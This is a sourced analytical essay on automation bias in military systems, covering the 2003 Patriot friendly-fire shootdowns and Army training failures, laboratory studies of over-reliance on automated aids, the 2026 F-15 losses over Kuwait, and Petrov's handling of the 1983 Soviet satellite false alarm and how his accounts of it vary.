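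Operational tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and training, tactics and standing procedures did not cover it. Users either never heard of it or did little about it. Crews could therefore go on believing that Patriot would not mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile or a ballistic missile, the two mistakes it made in 2003.

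The Army knew the system was weak at classification, but justified fielding it by assuming that operators would use their veto to make up for this. Hawley writes that nobody ever tested this assumption, which depended on operators detecting the fault when it occurred. They could hardly watch for it if they didn't know about it.

Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 made the problem seem less urgent. The branch developed a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Reacting quickly and engaging early can save lives when the missile is real, but combined with unquestioning trust, they remove the time in which an operator might discover a mistake.

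Training reinforced the culture. According to Hawley, the Army taught crews to fight an air battle much as it taught them to set up the equipment, by repeating a fixed routine until they did it well. The Army's board of inquiry criticised these "rote drills" for leaving out high-level judgement. The assessments covered little beyond the drills, so crews who passed believed they were ready for combat, and so did their commanders. The board concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard".

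The branch also tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key positions in the battery's control station and at battalion headquarters. After the 1991 war, the Army had reduced its crews' experience and training while relying more on automatic mode. Hawley attributes this partly to the common belief that a more automated system needs less skilled people. He argues that such a system needs more skilled people, because an operator who may have to overrule a computer must understand how it reaches its answers as well as how to work the controls.

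This account makes the crews look much less culpable, because in Hawley's view they did what the Army had trained them to do. But it only partly explains the two particular shots. The laboratory studied the branch as a whole, so its findings apply equally to crews who did not shoot down friendly aircraft, including the crew of the battery farther south that held its fire on the night Nathan White died. The training and culture probably made a wrong shot more likely, while the time available and the state of the launchers helped determine which battery fired.

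Hawley also has a professional stake in this conclusion, since a specialist in human performance might be expected to find that the Army had neglected it. However, the Army's own board and the Defense Science Board came to similar conclusions, and Hawley criticizes his own profession too. He reviewed two decades of assessments by the Army's human-factors specialists and found that they had kept studying controls, displays and symbols while the operator's job changed. Many of the problems of 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests, but the specialists usually let others dismiss them as training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. None of the assessments mentioned the Vincennes, although the human-factors literature had discussed that case widely.

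### The warning of 1992

In 1992, eleven years before the invasion, Hawley was working at Fort Bliss on a project about automation in command and control. After reading the research on how people perform alongside automated systems, he concluded that the Army would run into trouble if it kept using Patriot in automatic mode. Anecdotal reports from the 1991 war already described close calls with friendly aircraft, which people blamed on classification and identification errors.

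He put his case to the people developing Patriot and its training, but "got nowhere". To focus the discussion, he wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which he did not publish at the time. The project ended late that year, and he moved on to other work.

After the shootdowns, Hawley gave the paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a warrant officer, one of the inquiry's main technical specialists. The warrant officer asked whether Hawley had really written it in 1992, and said it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

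That is generous to the paper. Hawley is the only source for the conversation, and a summary of general research could hardly have predicted interference between radars on the road to Baghdad or a failed transponder in a Tornado. It could predict that crews would believe the computer when it was wrong. Since the paper relied on existing research, the Army did not need Hawley's foresight to see that risk.

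Hawley's best-known conclusion, which he draws from this history, is that a badly trained crew makes an automated system fully automated in practice. In semi-automatic mode, this is true only if the crew approve whatever the computer recommends, in which case their veto has no effect.

Echo Battery is an exception to Hawley's rule. Its officers were no better trained the day after White's death, but they ignored the fifteen missiles on their screen because they no longer trusted what it showed. A poorly trained crew can therefore override the machine as well as accept its answer, but it has no way to tell which warnings to believe. Echo's officers might also have held fire against fifteen real missiles.

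Hawley has also become less sure that better training would be enough. By 2017 he no longer knew what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon, and he said it was in many respects unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. He still recommends more training, presumably because crews can improve a good deal without becoming reliable.

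### Eighty students and an unreliable aid

Some of the support for Hawley's argument comes from laboratory experiments with simulated flights. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) presented one of these experiments, by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, as cause for alarm about modern cockpits. The full results, in Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, are less one-sided.

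Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press the correct button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this group that the aid could make mistakes but that all the other instruments were always accurate.

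Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no message for six of them, so a student relying on it could miss the problem, which is called an omission error. For another six, the aid recommended a response that the instruments contradicted, and following that advice was a commission error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
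| Missed events, of the 6 with no message | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong recommendations followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students without the aid missed 3 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with about 41 per cent for students who had it. They also followed about two-thirds of its six wrong recommendations, although the evidence against each one was on the same screen. Of the students with the aid, 23 per cent followed all six and only one followed none.

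The students relied on the aid too much even though they underrated it. They estimated that it was right about 82 per cent of the time, when its true reliability was 94 per cent, so Vane's "absolute trust" cannot explain their behaviour. Asking a Patriot operator whether the system can be wrong would therefore be a poor test of whether he will check it.

Even so, the aid improved the students' total score by about five events in a hundred. It helped with the ordinary events, which were far more numerous, and the score counted every mistake equally. But in air defence a single error can kill an aircraft's crew, if it is one of commission, or let a missile through, if it is one of omission. An aid that raises the average score may still be dangerous if its rare errors do serious harm.

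The students had little at stake beyond their course requirements, and nobody was shooting at them. Unlike the crew that shot down the Tornado, they also had a second instrument that they knew to be accurate. The experiment is closer to the F/A-18 shootdown, in which the crew could get the target's speed by pressing a button.

### Colleagues, training and experience

Having a second person check the first did not help in a study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. Two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the machine did not report, and just as likely to follow its wrong instructions. This is a problem for a Patriot control station, where two people sit in a van and look at the same classification. A second person helps more if he has other information, as the operators aboard USS Sides did.

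Teaching participants about automation bias and the errors it causes had a more mixed effect, reducing commission errors but not omission errors. Both Patriot shootdowns resembled commission errors, since the crews acted on false information the system displayed. Such training might have helped them, provided they also had something to check the display against.

Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights. Pilots who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. But the pilots' performance did not change significantly when the researchers tried to make them accountable as part of the experiment. Perhaps being careful makes people feel accountable, rather than the reverse. Armed forces should therefore not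 expect threats of blame to make operators check much more carefully.

The pilots also tended to remember seeing cues that were absent but that they would have expected to see. Crew members of the Vincennes made a similar mistake, which the Navy attributed to scenario fulfilment. An operator's honest recollection that he checked the display is therefore weak evidence that he did.

Experience does not reliably prevent this either. Wrong recommendations from a decision-support system have made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the less experienced were more likely to follow them. More experienced pilots have made more omission errors, possibly because years of reliable equipment gave them less reason to check. This complicates the laboratory's complaint about inexperienced Patriot crews. The kind of experience matters more than its length,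 because ten years with a system that never visibly fails could make an operator more trusting.

### When people trust a machine too little

People also reject good advice from machines. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Participants' responses to the advice also depended on the difficulty of the task, their confidence in themselves and whether the aid was described as highly tested.

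The survey respondents were members of the public, so the exact shape of this curve may differ for soldiers. But it suggests that short courses carry a danger, because a soldier who has learned how to use Patriot and heard about its successes may trust it more than either a novice or someone who knows how its classification works.

People also lose trust in a machine faster than they gain it. In experiments, a machine's failures affect how people use it more than its successes do. This fits Echo Battery's abrupt change from firing at a false missile to ignoring fifteen of them. A crew that sees no failures in training and then a fatal one in combat is likely to trust the machine too much before the failure and too little after it.

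Hawley only briefly mentions the danger of trusting the system too little, which he says arises during a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He advises building trust gradually, through experience of when the system is reliable and when it needs scrutiny. A Patriot crew might, for example, readily accept a ballistic-missile warning during a salvo that other sensors have confirmed, but doubt a single missile track above a road full of Patriot radars. Crews could learn this only from exercises in which the system was sometimes wrong.

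### What the Army changed

The laboratory gave Vane two main recommendations in October 2004. The first was that the Army should reconsider the roles of the computer and the operators, and who commanded the operators, so that soldiers really made the decision to fire. The laboratory did not count uncritical agreement with the computer as making the decision. The second was that the Army should develop more expert crews. The Defense Science Board added that training should include confusing scenarios with surprises that nobody had briefed the crews about.

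The most ambitious change was a new fire coordination centre at battalion headquarters, which Hawley compares to the combat information centre on an Aegis cruiser. If it worked, it would take over the decision to fire from the existing control stations. The air defence branch was in effect admitting that two people in a van could not do the job alone. The comparison also raises some doubt about the new centre, because the crew of the Vincennes shot down an airliner from a similar one.

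A larger team also needs time to confer. Hawley writes that the crew in the Tornado case had less than ten seconds to decide, whereas the RAF Board of Inquiry put it at about a minute. A coordination centre with good data might well have recognised the aircraft in a minute, but with only ten seconds it would have needed to identify the aircraft beforehand.

The Army tried out the new centre in an operational test of PDB-6, a software upgrade meant to correct many of the faults that had appeared in Iraq. A unit trained for the test from autumn 2005 to summer 2006 and completed the scheduled training events, but did not reach the required standard. During the test, attacks on friendly aircraft were again "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks, wrongly matched tracks and lost network connections.

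Hawley warned that the crews' poor training made it difficult to judge from this result whether the software and the coordination centre were any good. The Army had repeated its old mistake of training crews poorly, even while testing the remedy for it. Its evaluators concluded that PDB-6 demanded more of operators than the current training standard provided, but the request to release the software left out most of the human problems.

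The Army did adopt some reforms. Hawley thinks the most important is that it now accepts that Patriot can be wrong. It also added oversight to the decisions that lead to a shot. Trainees practise incidents like those of 2003 and learn how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. This addresses commission errors, which training has reduced in experiments, but a query provides independent evidence only if the answer doesn't depend on the faulty classification.

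The Army also changed its rules on when crews may use automatic mode. Under its later manual, as Brookings describes it, crews may engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether to fire. They may use either mode against ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, and typically use automatic mode.

This protects aircraft that Patriot correctly classifies as aircraft. It would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the false labels would have put them in the category that crews usually let the computer fire on. After the Tornado loss, commanders in Iraq had required semi-automatic mode against anti-radiation missiles, so the later practice was less cautious on this point than the wartime one.

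By 2017 the Army had still not lengthened its training substantially, and soldiers still moved on from Patriot's control stations before they became truly proficient. Hawley reported that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when a test departed from its script and presented operators with something they had not trained for. He gives no rates, so the errors may have become rarer. But a human veto is most needed in unscripted situations, because designers can program the computer to handle the situations they foresee.

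The Navy has at least tried to spread its lessons more widely. Air Force Times reports that Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation of the USS Gettysburg, advised sending his findings to dozens of units and commands. Findings about Patriot's misclassifications also existed before 2003, but they did not reach the soldiers who needed them.

### The three F-15s over Kuwait

In the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, another friendly-fire incident looked at first like a repeat of the Patriot shootdowns. Three American F-15Es came down over Kuwait just after 7 a.m. on 2 March, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones.

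Kuwait has Patriot batteries, so many people took "air defenses" to mean a Patriot. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Patriot missile was responsible and treated the incident as a warning about AI. It also mentioned a Wall Street Journal report that attributed the incident to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter instead.

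The evidence that the fighter was responsible is much better. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible* (2026) summarises the newspaper's account, in which three people familiar with the initial reports described a single jet firing three missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites its own sources, who said that ground fire was no longer the leading theory. A former fighter pilot told the magazine that the crews' survival suggested small heat-seeking missiles fired from behind. A Patriot missile would probably have done far more damage.

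A video also appears to show the F/A-18 close to one of the burning F-15s. Newdick (2026), in *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day*, says the video is unconfirmed but thinks it shows an attack within visual range. By May, Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated as fact that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three F-15s.

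Official publications have given less detail. The October update of the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026) lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but does not identify the shooter. A Kuwaiti fighter almost certainly fired the missiles, but no published investigation explains why.

Without such an explanation, the incident offers no evidence for automation bias. A pilot who fires a short-range missile at an aircraft he can see is in a different position from a Patriot crew looking at a symbol on a screen. A former F/A-18 pilot suggested to Newdick that a ground controller might have given the shooter a false identification, and that the shooter then saw what he expected to see, but he found even that barely plausible. The former pilot could imagine someone launching one missile by accident, but not three. Kuwaiti forces were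 also on edge, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day before.

People can misidentify aircraft by eye. In 1994 two American F-15 pilots visually misidentified two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and shot them down, killing 26 people. If the F-15s lost over Kuwait were misidentified the same way, more scepticism about computers would not have saved them.

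The same caution applies to the F-16 that another American aircraft shot down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the pilot ejected safely and the investigation is still under way. US Central Command attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting", which the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire". The new term doesn't specify whether the pilot who fired misread the instruments or the instruments were wrong.

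## What Petrov knew when the alarm sounded

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov also received a false warning from a machine, but he rejected it. In September 1983 he was 44, an engineer by training, and in command of the night shift at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Oko satellites. Fogarty could check the Vincennes crew's memories against the Aegis tapes, but anyone reconstructing Petrov's night has to rely mostly on his own interviews, as the British think tank Chatham House does in its study of the incident.

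### Five launches

Petrov's command post was on a mezzanine above a control room the size of a gymnasium. There were 80 technicians and 40 officers below him, according to a 2004 interview in the Sun Journal, an American newspaper. Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a siren went off and a red panel lit up with the word "launch". The satellites had apparently detected a missile leaving Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

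The warning came at a tense time. On 1 September Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard, and since 1981 the KGB had been looking for signs that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear strike.

Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that he stared at the screen for a few seconds, unable to move. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest", which appeared on his console as the figure 3, according to Chatham House. A minute later the siren sounded again for a second launch. A third, fourth and fifth followed, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

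The Sun Journal reports that Petrov had written the emergency protocol himself. It required him to go by the computer's readings and inform his superiors of an attack at once. Instead he telephoned the duty officer at headquarters and reported a malfunction, without knowing whether he was right. He told the BBC that 23 minutes passed before he realised nothing had happened.

Some accounts leave out the telephone call. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. The BBC summarises the story the same way, although Petrov describes making the call in its interview. The two versions are easy to confuse because Petrov told headquarters about the alarm but did not endorse it as a warning of attack.

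### How sunlight looked like a missile

Oko's designers had tried hard to keep sunlight from causing false alarms. Each satellite watched the American missile fields from high above northern Europe, at such a shallow angle that a rising missile would appear against black space. Podvig calculates that a satellite had this view for only about six hours a day, so several had to take turns. Forden and colleagues write that nine were in use in 1983, but Podvig's list of launches and failures implies that seven were working that night. Cosmos 1382 was watching the missile fields at the time.

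The shallow angle also dimmed the sunlight that clouds and the ground reflected towards the satellite, because the light had to cross a long stretch of air. A filter probably dimmed it further. Missile exhaust is rich in water vapour and carbon dioxide, which glow strongly at particular infrared wavelengths when hot. The same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb light at those wavelengths, so the earth looks fairly dark. Forden and colleagues think the sensors used a wavelength of either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. At the shorter wavelength, a missile would be invisible until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, and at the longer one, until it had climbed 30 to 40 kilometres. The designers had accepted missing roughly the first minute of a missile's flight to reduce false alarms.

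Very high clouds could defeat this arrangement, because they lie above most of the absorbing air. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in all directions, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that clouds reflected the light like mirrors. Forden and colleagues found that a line from Cosmos 1382 through Malmstrom would have pointed at the sun just as the alarm went off. They suggest that successive clouds then caught the light and the system counted each flash as a launch. They call the clouds a guess, but the alignment gives Petrov's story some support that does not depend on his memory of what he was thinking.

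Podvig attributes the alarm to software that could not handle reflected sunlight. The sensors had detected real light, but the computer misinterpreted it. Patriot's computer later made a similar error when it misclassified a Tornado whose path the radar had apparently measured correctly. Forden thinks this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational the previous year. If so, nobody at Serpukhov-15 could have recognised the fault from experience.

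### Too few missiles

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He had been trained to expect hundreds, launched at once to destroy the Soviet Union's ability to retaliate. According to Chatham House, he also did not expect an attack to come from only one base.

The report of only five missiles gave Petrov a strong reason to doubt the alarm, because a real first strike was very unlikely to be so small. His knowledge of American strategy was also independent evidence, since it had not come from the satellite. Oko sometimes missed individual launches, so there could have been more than five, but it was unlikely to have missed hundreds.

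The argument had gaps. The number of reported launches was still rising while Petrov was thinking, and he could not know that the fifth would be the last. A few missiles might also be the start of a larger attack. Forden and colleagues explain that in 1995 Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket on a path that a single American missile might have taken to blind them with nuclear explosions at high altitude. Missiles from Montana would have taken longer to do this, though, than missiles from submarines, which could fire from much closer.

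An accidental or unauthorised launch is harder to rule out, because Petrov's reasoning was about how a government would start a war. If five missiles had left Malmstrom by mistake, his superiors would have needed to know.

### A new system and a confident computer

Oko had been on combat duty for about a year. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms are more common when a warning system is new. Petrov knew Oko's flaws firsthand because he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

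The satellites were unreliable too. Podvig's list shows that one launched in April 1983 destroyed itself in August, and another launched in July never reached its working orbit. But a dead satellite is more likely to miss an attack than to report one that isn't happening, so these failures gave less reason to suspect a false alarm than the software problems did.

The system was new, which was a good reason to distrust any alarm it gave that year, but an officer with no other reason for doubt would have dismissed a real attack just as readily. Petrov needed something about this particular alarm that looked wrong, and he had both the number of missiles it reported and the confidence level the computer gave it.

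Petrov doubted the computer's "highest" rating, which most operators would have taken as a reason to believe the warning. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and that he was not sure it could have passed them all in the circumstances. Chatham House quotes a later remark that the system "technically could not give the highest degree of reliability" in such conditions. Only someone who knew how the computer produced its rating could have had this doubt. It is hard to judge how much weight the doubt deserved, because he did not tell the BBC which circumstances he meant.

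The 28 checks apparently all used the same satellite data, so together they were weaker evidence than 28 independent checks would have been. Light that resembled a missile closely enough to pass the first few could well have passed many of the others.

A reading from a second satellite would have been much better evidence. Podvig explains that the satellites' coverage overlapped partly because sunlight was unlikely to blind all of them at once. In a 2016 interview published after his death by the Boston broadcaster GBH (2017), Petrov recalled that he checked data from other satellites and that it also seemed to confirm the strike. Chatham House's account also includes this.

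This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of the alarm. If only Cosmos 1382 was in line with the sun and the clouds, the other satellites should have detected no launches. Perhaps the sunlight reached more than one of them, or the computer repeated one satellite's data in a way that looked like confirmation. Petrov may also have misremembered after 33 years. If he did see agreement between satellites, he had a better reason to believe the alarm than most accounts suggest.

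### The observers and the radars

Besides its main telescope, each satellite had several smaller ones that probably provided wide images of the earth in visible and infrared light. Operators used these images as an additional check. Petrov told the BBC that a group of operators, whom the BBC calls "satellite radar operators", had registered no missiles. They were most likely the people watching these images.

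The operators who checked the satellite images reported seeing no missile. They judged the images themselves, so their report was independent of the software, though it relied on the same satellites. Its value depends on whether they could have seen a missile. Chatham House writes that poor weather ruled out visual confirmation, in which case they would have seen nothing during a real attack either. If they had a clear view, Petrov should have given their report considerable weight.

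Petrov gave varying accounts of the operators' role in his decision. PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical article from a Russian research organisation, points out that in some interviews he said he was forbidden to use the operators' information, while in others he said their failure to confirm the launches helped him decide. These statements could both be true if he used the information despite the protocol.

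He also cited the fact that the ground radars had detected nothing. In a 2015 Associated Press interview, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, he said he knew the radars were more reliable than the satellites. But the radars could not detect warheads below the horizon, so a missile that Oko had just detected would not appear on them for roughly another 15 minutes.

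By every account, Petrov decided before the radars could have detected any missiles. Estimates of how long he took range from two to ten minutes. The radars would have shown nothing by then whether or not missiles were on their way, so the lack of a radar detection was almost no evidence that the alarm was false. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) lists it among his reasons, while noting that the radars would not have picked up the missiles until minutes later.

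The Soviet Union also had over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere and could in principle detect American launches almost at once. If these radars had detected nothing, that would have been stronger evidence against an attack, but Podvig writes that they never lived up to expectations or played a significant part in early warning.

If the ground radars had still detected no missiles after about 15 minutes, that would have been strong evidence of a false alarm. But waiting that long would have used up the extra warning time the satellites were meant to give Petrov.

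### What an engineer knew

Petrov was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's software, according to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018). He also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker to stay familiar with how the system behaved. On 26 September he was filling in for a sick colleague.

Petrov knew what the protocol required when the computer gave its highest rating, but he also knew that the rating came from a program he and his colleagues were still correcting. An operator who had only practised the protocol would not have known this. Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert who had met him, thought Petrov had not been conditioned to accept a computer's assessment as final. The Patriot crews of 2003 had no comparable knowledge of their system's faults.

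Petrov partly credited his education for his decision. He told the BBC that he was the only officer in his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues were professional soldiers taught to give and obey orders. The Sun Journal instead describes him as a military engineer who trained in Kiev and graduated with top honours. Whichever account is right, his technical knowledge probably mattered more than whether his college was civilian.

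Petrov believed that any of his colleagues would have confirmed the attack. Nobody can test this, but his strongest reason for doubting the alarm was that five missiles were too few, and any officer who had sat through the same briefings could have noticed that without being an engineer. His technical background probably helped most with the next step, concluding that the computer was wrong rather than the briefings.

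Familiarity with a system can also make people trust it more. In 2015 Petrov told TIME that he and his colleagues had designed Oko so that it could not give a false alarm. A developer who believed he had succeeded might have been slower than anyone else in the room to doubt the warning. Petrov had recently been finding faults in the software, which may be why his knowledge made him sceptical.

### How his story changed

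David Hoffman of the Washington Post interviewed Petrov in 1999. A note printed after *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) summarises what Petrov told him. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) quotes more of the interview. The table compares that interview with four later ones.

| Interview | Time taken to decide | How sure he was | Reasons reported |
|---|---|---|---|
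| Hoffman, 1999 | Under five minutes | Largely a guess | Five missiles, known flaws, a "funny feeling in my gut" |
| Sun Journal, 2004 | Not given | "Not even close to 100 percent" | Five missiles |
| BBC, 2013 | Not given | 50-50, looking back | Alert too clear, no missiles seen by operators |
| Associated Press, 2015 | Not given | "Only 50/50" | No confirmation from radar |
| GBH, 2016 | About five minutes | More gut feeling than logic | Americans probably did not want war |

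The published BBC and Associated Press interviews omit Petrov's best argument, that there were too few missiles. He had already given it to Hoffman in 1999 and to the Sun Journal in 2004, so the journalists may have cut it.

Some of the discrepancies hardly matter. In the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*, Petrov was "drenched in sweat", but in the Sun Journal he said "I was not sweating". He told the Associated Press that his team was close to panic, but in 2016 he insisted they had not panicked. According to the Sun Journal, he ordered everyone back to their seats, but he told Hoffman that another officer had shouted at him to stay calm and do his job.

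Accounts also differ on how long he waited, from 15 minutes in the Sun Journal to 23 in the BBC interview. A missile from Montana would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so 23 minutes is closer to the time of impact. The Sun Journal describes the 15 minutes as a wait for the missiles to hit, but that figure is closer to when warheads should have appeared on radar.

Petrov may have called headquarters before the fifth launch appeared. He told the Russian news agency TASS that he called two minutes after the alarm, the PIR Center reports. In the BBC interview, he said a full minute passed between the first launch report and the second. If both memories are accurate and the later reports also came about a minute apart, he must have called before the fifth launch, so the number five cannot have been among his reasons at that moment. He would still have had a good argument, because starting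 a war with one or two missiles is even stranger than starting one with five. Physics Today describes a similar sequence, in which he suspected a false alarm from the start and held to this view as four more launches appeared.

Petrov's accounts of his motive are the hardest to reconcile. A film about him showed him acting to avoid starting a third world war, but his 2015 interview with the Associated Press suggests that the film-makers invented this motive. He said that he had no time to think about starting a third world war and had to decide how reliable the computer's information was. A year later he gave the film's motive as his own: "I told myself I won't be the cause of World War III."

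Petrov told his story for nearly two decades, mostly to journalists who regarded him as a hero, so we should expect some changes in his account. The 2015 version is more believable because it contradicts the flattering story and is closer to what he told Hoffman. His basic account is the same across the interviews: a siren sounded, the system reported one launch and then four more, and within minutes he decided, without being sure, that the alarm was false.

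### Other Soviet testimony

Petrov did not keep a log during the alarm, so the times remain unsettled. The Sun Journal explains that he had an intercom in one hand and the telephone in the other. He later received a reprimand for not keeping the log.

Colonel General Yuri Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile-defence forces, made the incident public in the 1990s. Podvig draws much of his history of Oko, including its faulty spacecraft and software, from Votintsev's memoirs. As a superior, Votintsev had little reason to invent an embarrassing failure in his own service, so his account supports the claims that the system gave a false alarm and that Petrov was involved. However, he could not have known at first hand what Petrov was thinking before Petrov called.

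Petrov's memories of Votintsev are inconsistent too. According to Russia Matters, Petrov recalled that the general praised him immediately afterwards. The Associated Press reports that his commanding officer, whom it identifies as Votintsev, did not support him at the time. The general may have praised him that night and failed to defend him during the investigation.

Lieutenant General Vasily Lata, who answered written questions for the PIR Center's article in 2020, also accepts that the false alarm happened. He recalled that the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet part of the system for controlling nuclear forces, and that the duty officers were inexperienced and taken by surprise. His account of the satellites' status conflicts with Podvig, who dates Oko's combat duty from 1982, and with Forden and colleagues, who write that the Soviet Union had brought it into its strategic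 command system in 1983. The disagreement may be partly a matter of terminology, because a system can enter service officially before commanders rely on it.

Petrov described a red button at his post, under a sealed metal cap, with no wires attached. Lata replied that Serpukhov-15 had never had one. This disagreement does not affect Petrov's reasons for doubting the alarm, but it is a reason not to rely on vivid details that only he reported.

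### Judgment and luck

The two statements that his chances were even differ slightly in meaning. In the Associated Press interview, Petrov was describing how he felt when he realised he had to decide. The BBC reports an estimate he made 30 years later, when he knew the alarm had been false.

Even odds of an attack were probably too pessimistic. Podvig told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, that false alarms were relatively common, whereas the United States had never launched a nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. Petrov also had a report of very few missiles from a new system with known faults. These facts made a false alarm considerably more likely than an attack, even in that tense autumn. Petrov remembered agreement between satellites, which would have been evidence of an attack if it was real.

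Petrov was only half sure, but he did not necessarily choose at random. His reasoning depended on the number of missiles Oko reported. He refused to confirm an attack by five, but he would probably have confirmed the massive attack that he had been trained to expect. To that extent his refusal showed discernment. The conflict between the 2015 and 2016 interviews matters because, if he had really resolved not to cause a world war whatever the screen displayed, he would have refused in either case.

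Petrov was lucky in the kind of mistake the system made. Forden points out that if the sunlight had produced hundreds of launch reports, the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles by mistake. Petrov's best argument would have been useless against such an alarm, leaving him little to rely on except his distrust of the software and whatever the operators could see. It was also lucky that the commander on duty knew the software, since Petrov was there only because a colleague was ill.

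## Whether Petrov's decision was a veto

Petrov controlled no weapon, so his refusal could matter only by influencing what other people did. He reported to officers who would make their own assessments, and he was several steps below anyone who could order an attack.

It is unclear whether Petrov had a recognised right to reject the warning. Forden and colleagues say his centre had a duty to validate satellite warnings, which would have given him a formal veto over the warning, though not over a launch. But according to the PIR Center, analysis was not part of his duties, and he had to pass the signal to the main warning centre, which would compare it with data from other sensors. If so, he had no formal veto and was exceeding his authority.

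Petrov had no power to decide on a launch, but that does not prove the PIR Center's conclusion that he could not have affected one. The tactical information coordinator aboard the Vincennes also had no authority to fire, yet his false report that the aircraft was descending may have helped persuade the captain, who had that authority, to fire.

Asking what would have happened without Petrov's judgment is more useful here than asking about his rank. Suppose the satellites, the five reported launches and the computer's "highest" rating had been the same, but Petrov had been required to endorse whatever the computer reported. Headquarters would then have received a confirmed warning of a missile attack. If Soviet leaders would have launched in response, his refusal had the effect of a veto, whatever his formal duties were. If somebody else would have caught the error, or the leaders would have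 waited, his refusal changed the report but not the outcome.

Petrov could not have kept the alarm to himself. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks it went automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, followed by Petrov's assessment. Forden and colleagues also suspect this, because Petrov remembered people calling him to ask for more information. His superiors probably already had the computer's warning and were waiting to hear whether the officer in charge agreed.

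### Minutes to decide

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, believed that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had heard that an attack was under way and had only a couple of minutes to decide.

Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of a history of nuclear accidents, argues that neither superpower could safely wait for warheads to land before responding, because a few could have killed its leaders or cut them off from their forces. The Soviet Union therefore followed the United States in adopting launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads land. Leaders who expect that within minutes they will be unable to retaliate have a strong reason to act on an alarm that may be false.

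Such a policy leaves little time for review. In PBS Frontline's *Russian Roulette*, Blair estimated that Russian commanders had ten minutes to detect an attack, assess it and decide. Arms Control Wonk's *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (2007) quotes his description of the process in both countries as "going to war by checklist". When senior officers have less time to examine the evidence themselves, they must rely more on the first assessment they receive, which in this case was Petrov's.

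The timing added to the danger, because a confirmed warning in September 1983 would have reached people who already feared an attack. The KGB was looking for signs of a surprise strike, and the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents, notes that KGB agents were to make this search their main objective. In April 1983, US Navy fighters flew over Soviet military facilities in the Kuril Islands. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Moscow fired air defence officers for failing to respond, and that units across the Soviet Far East stayed on maximum alert through the summer.

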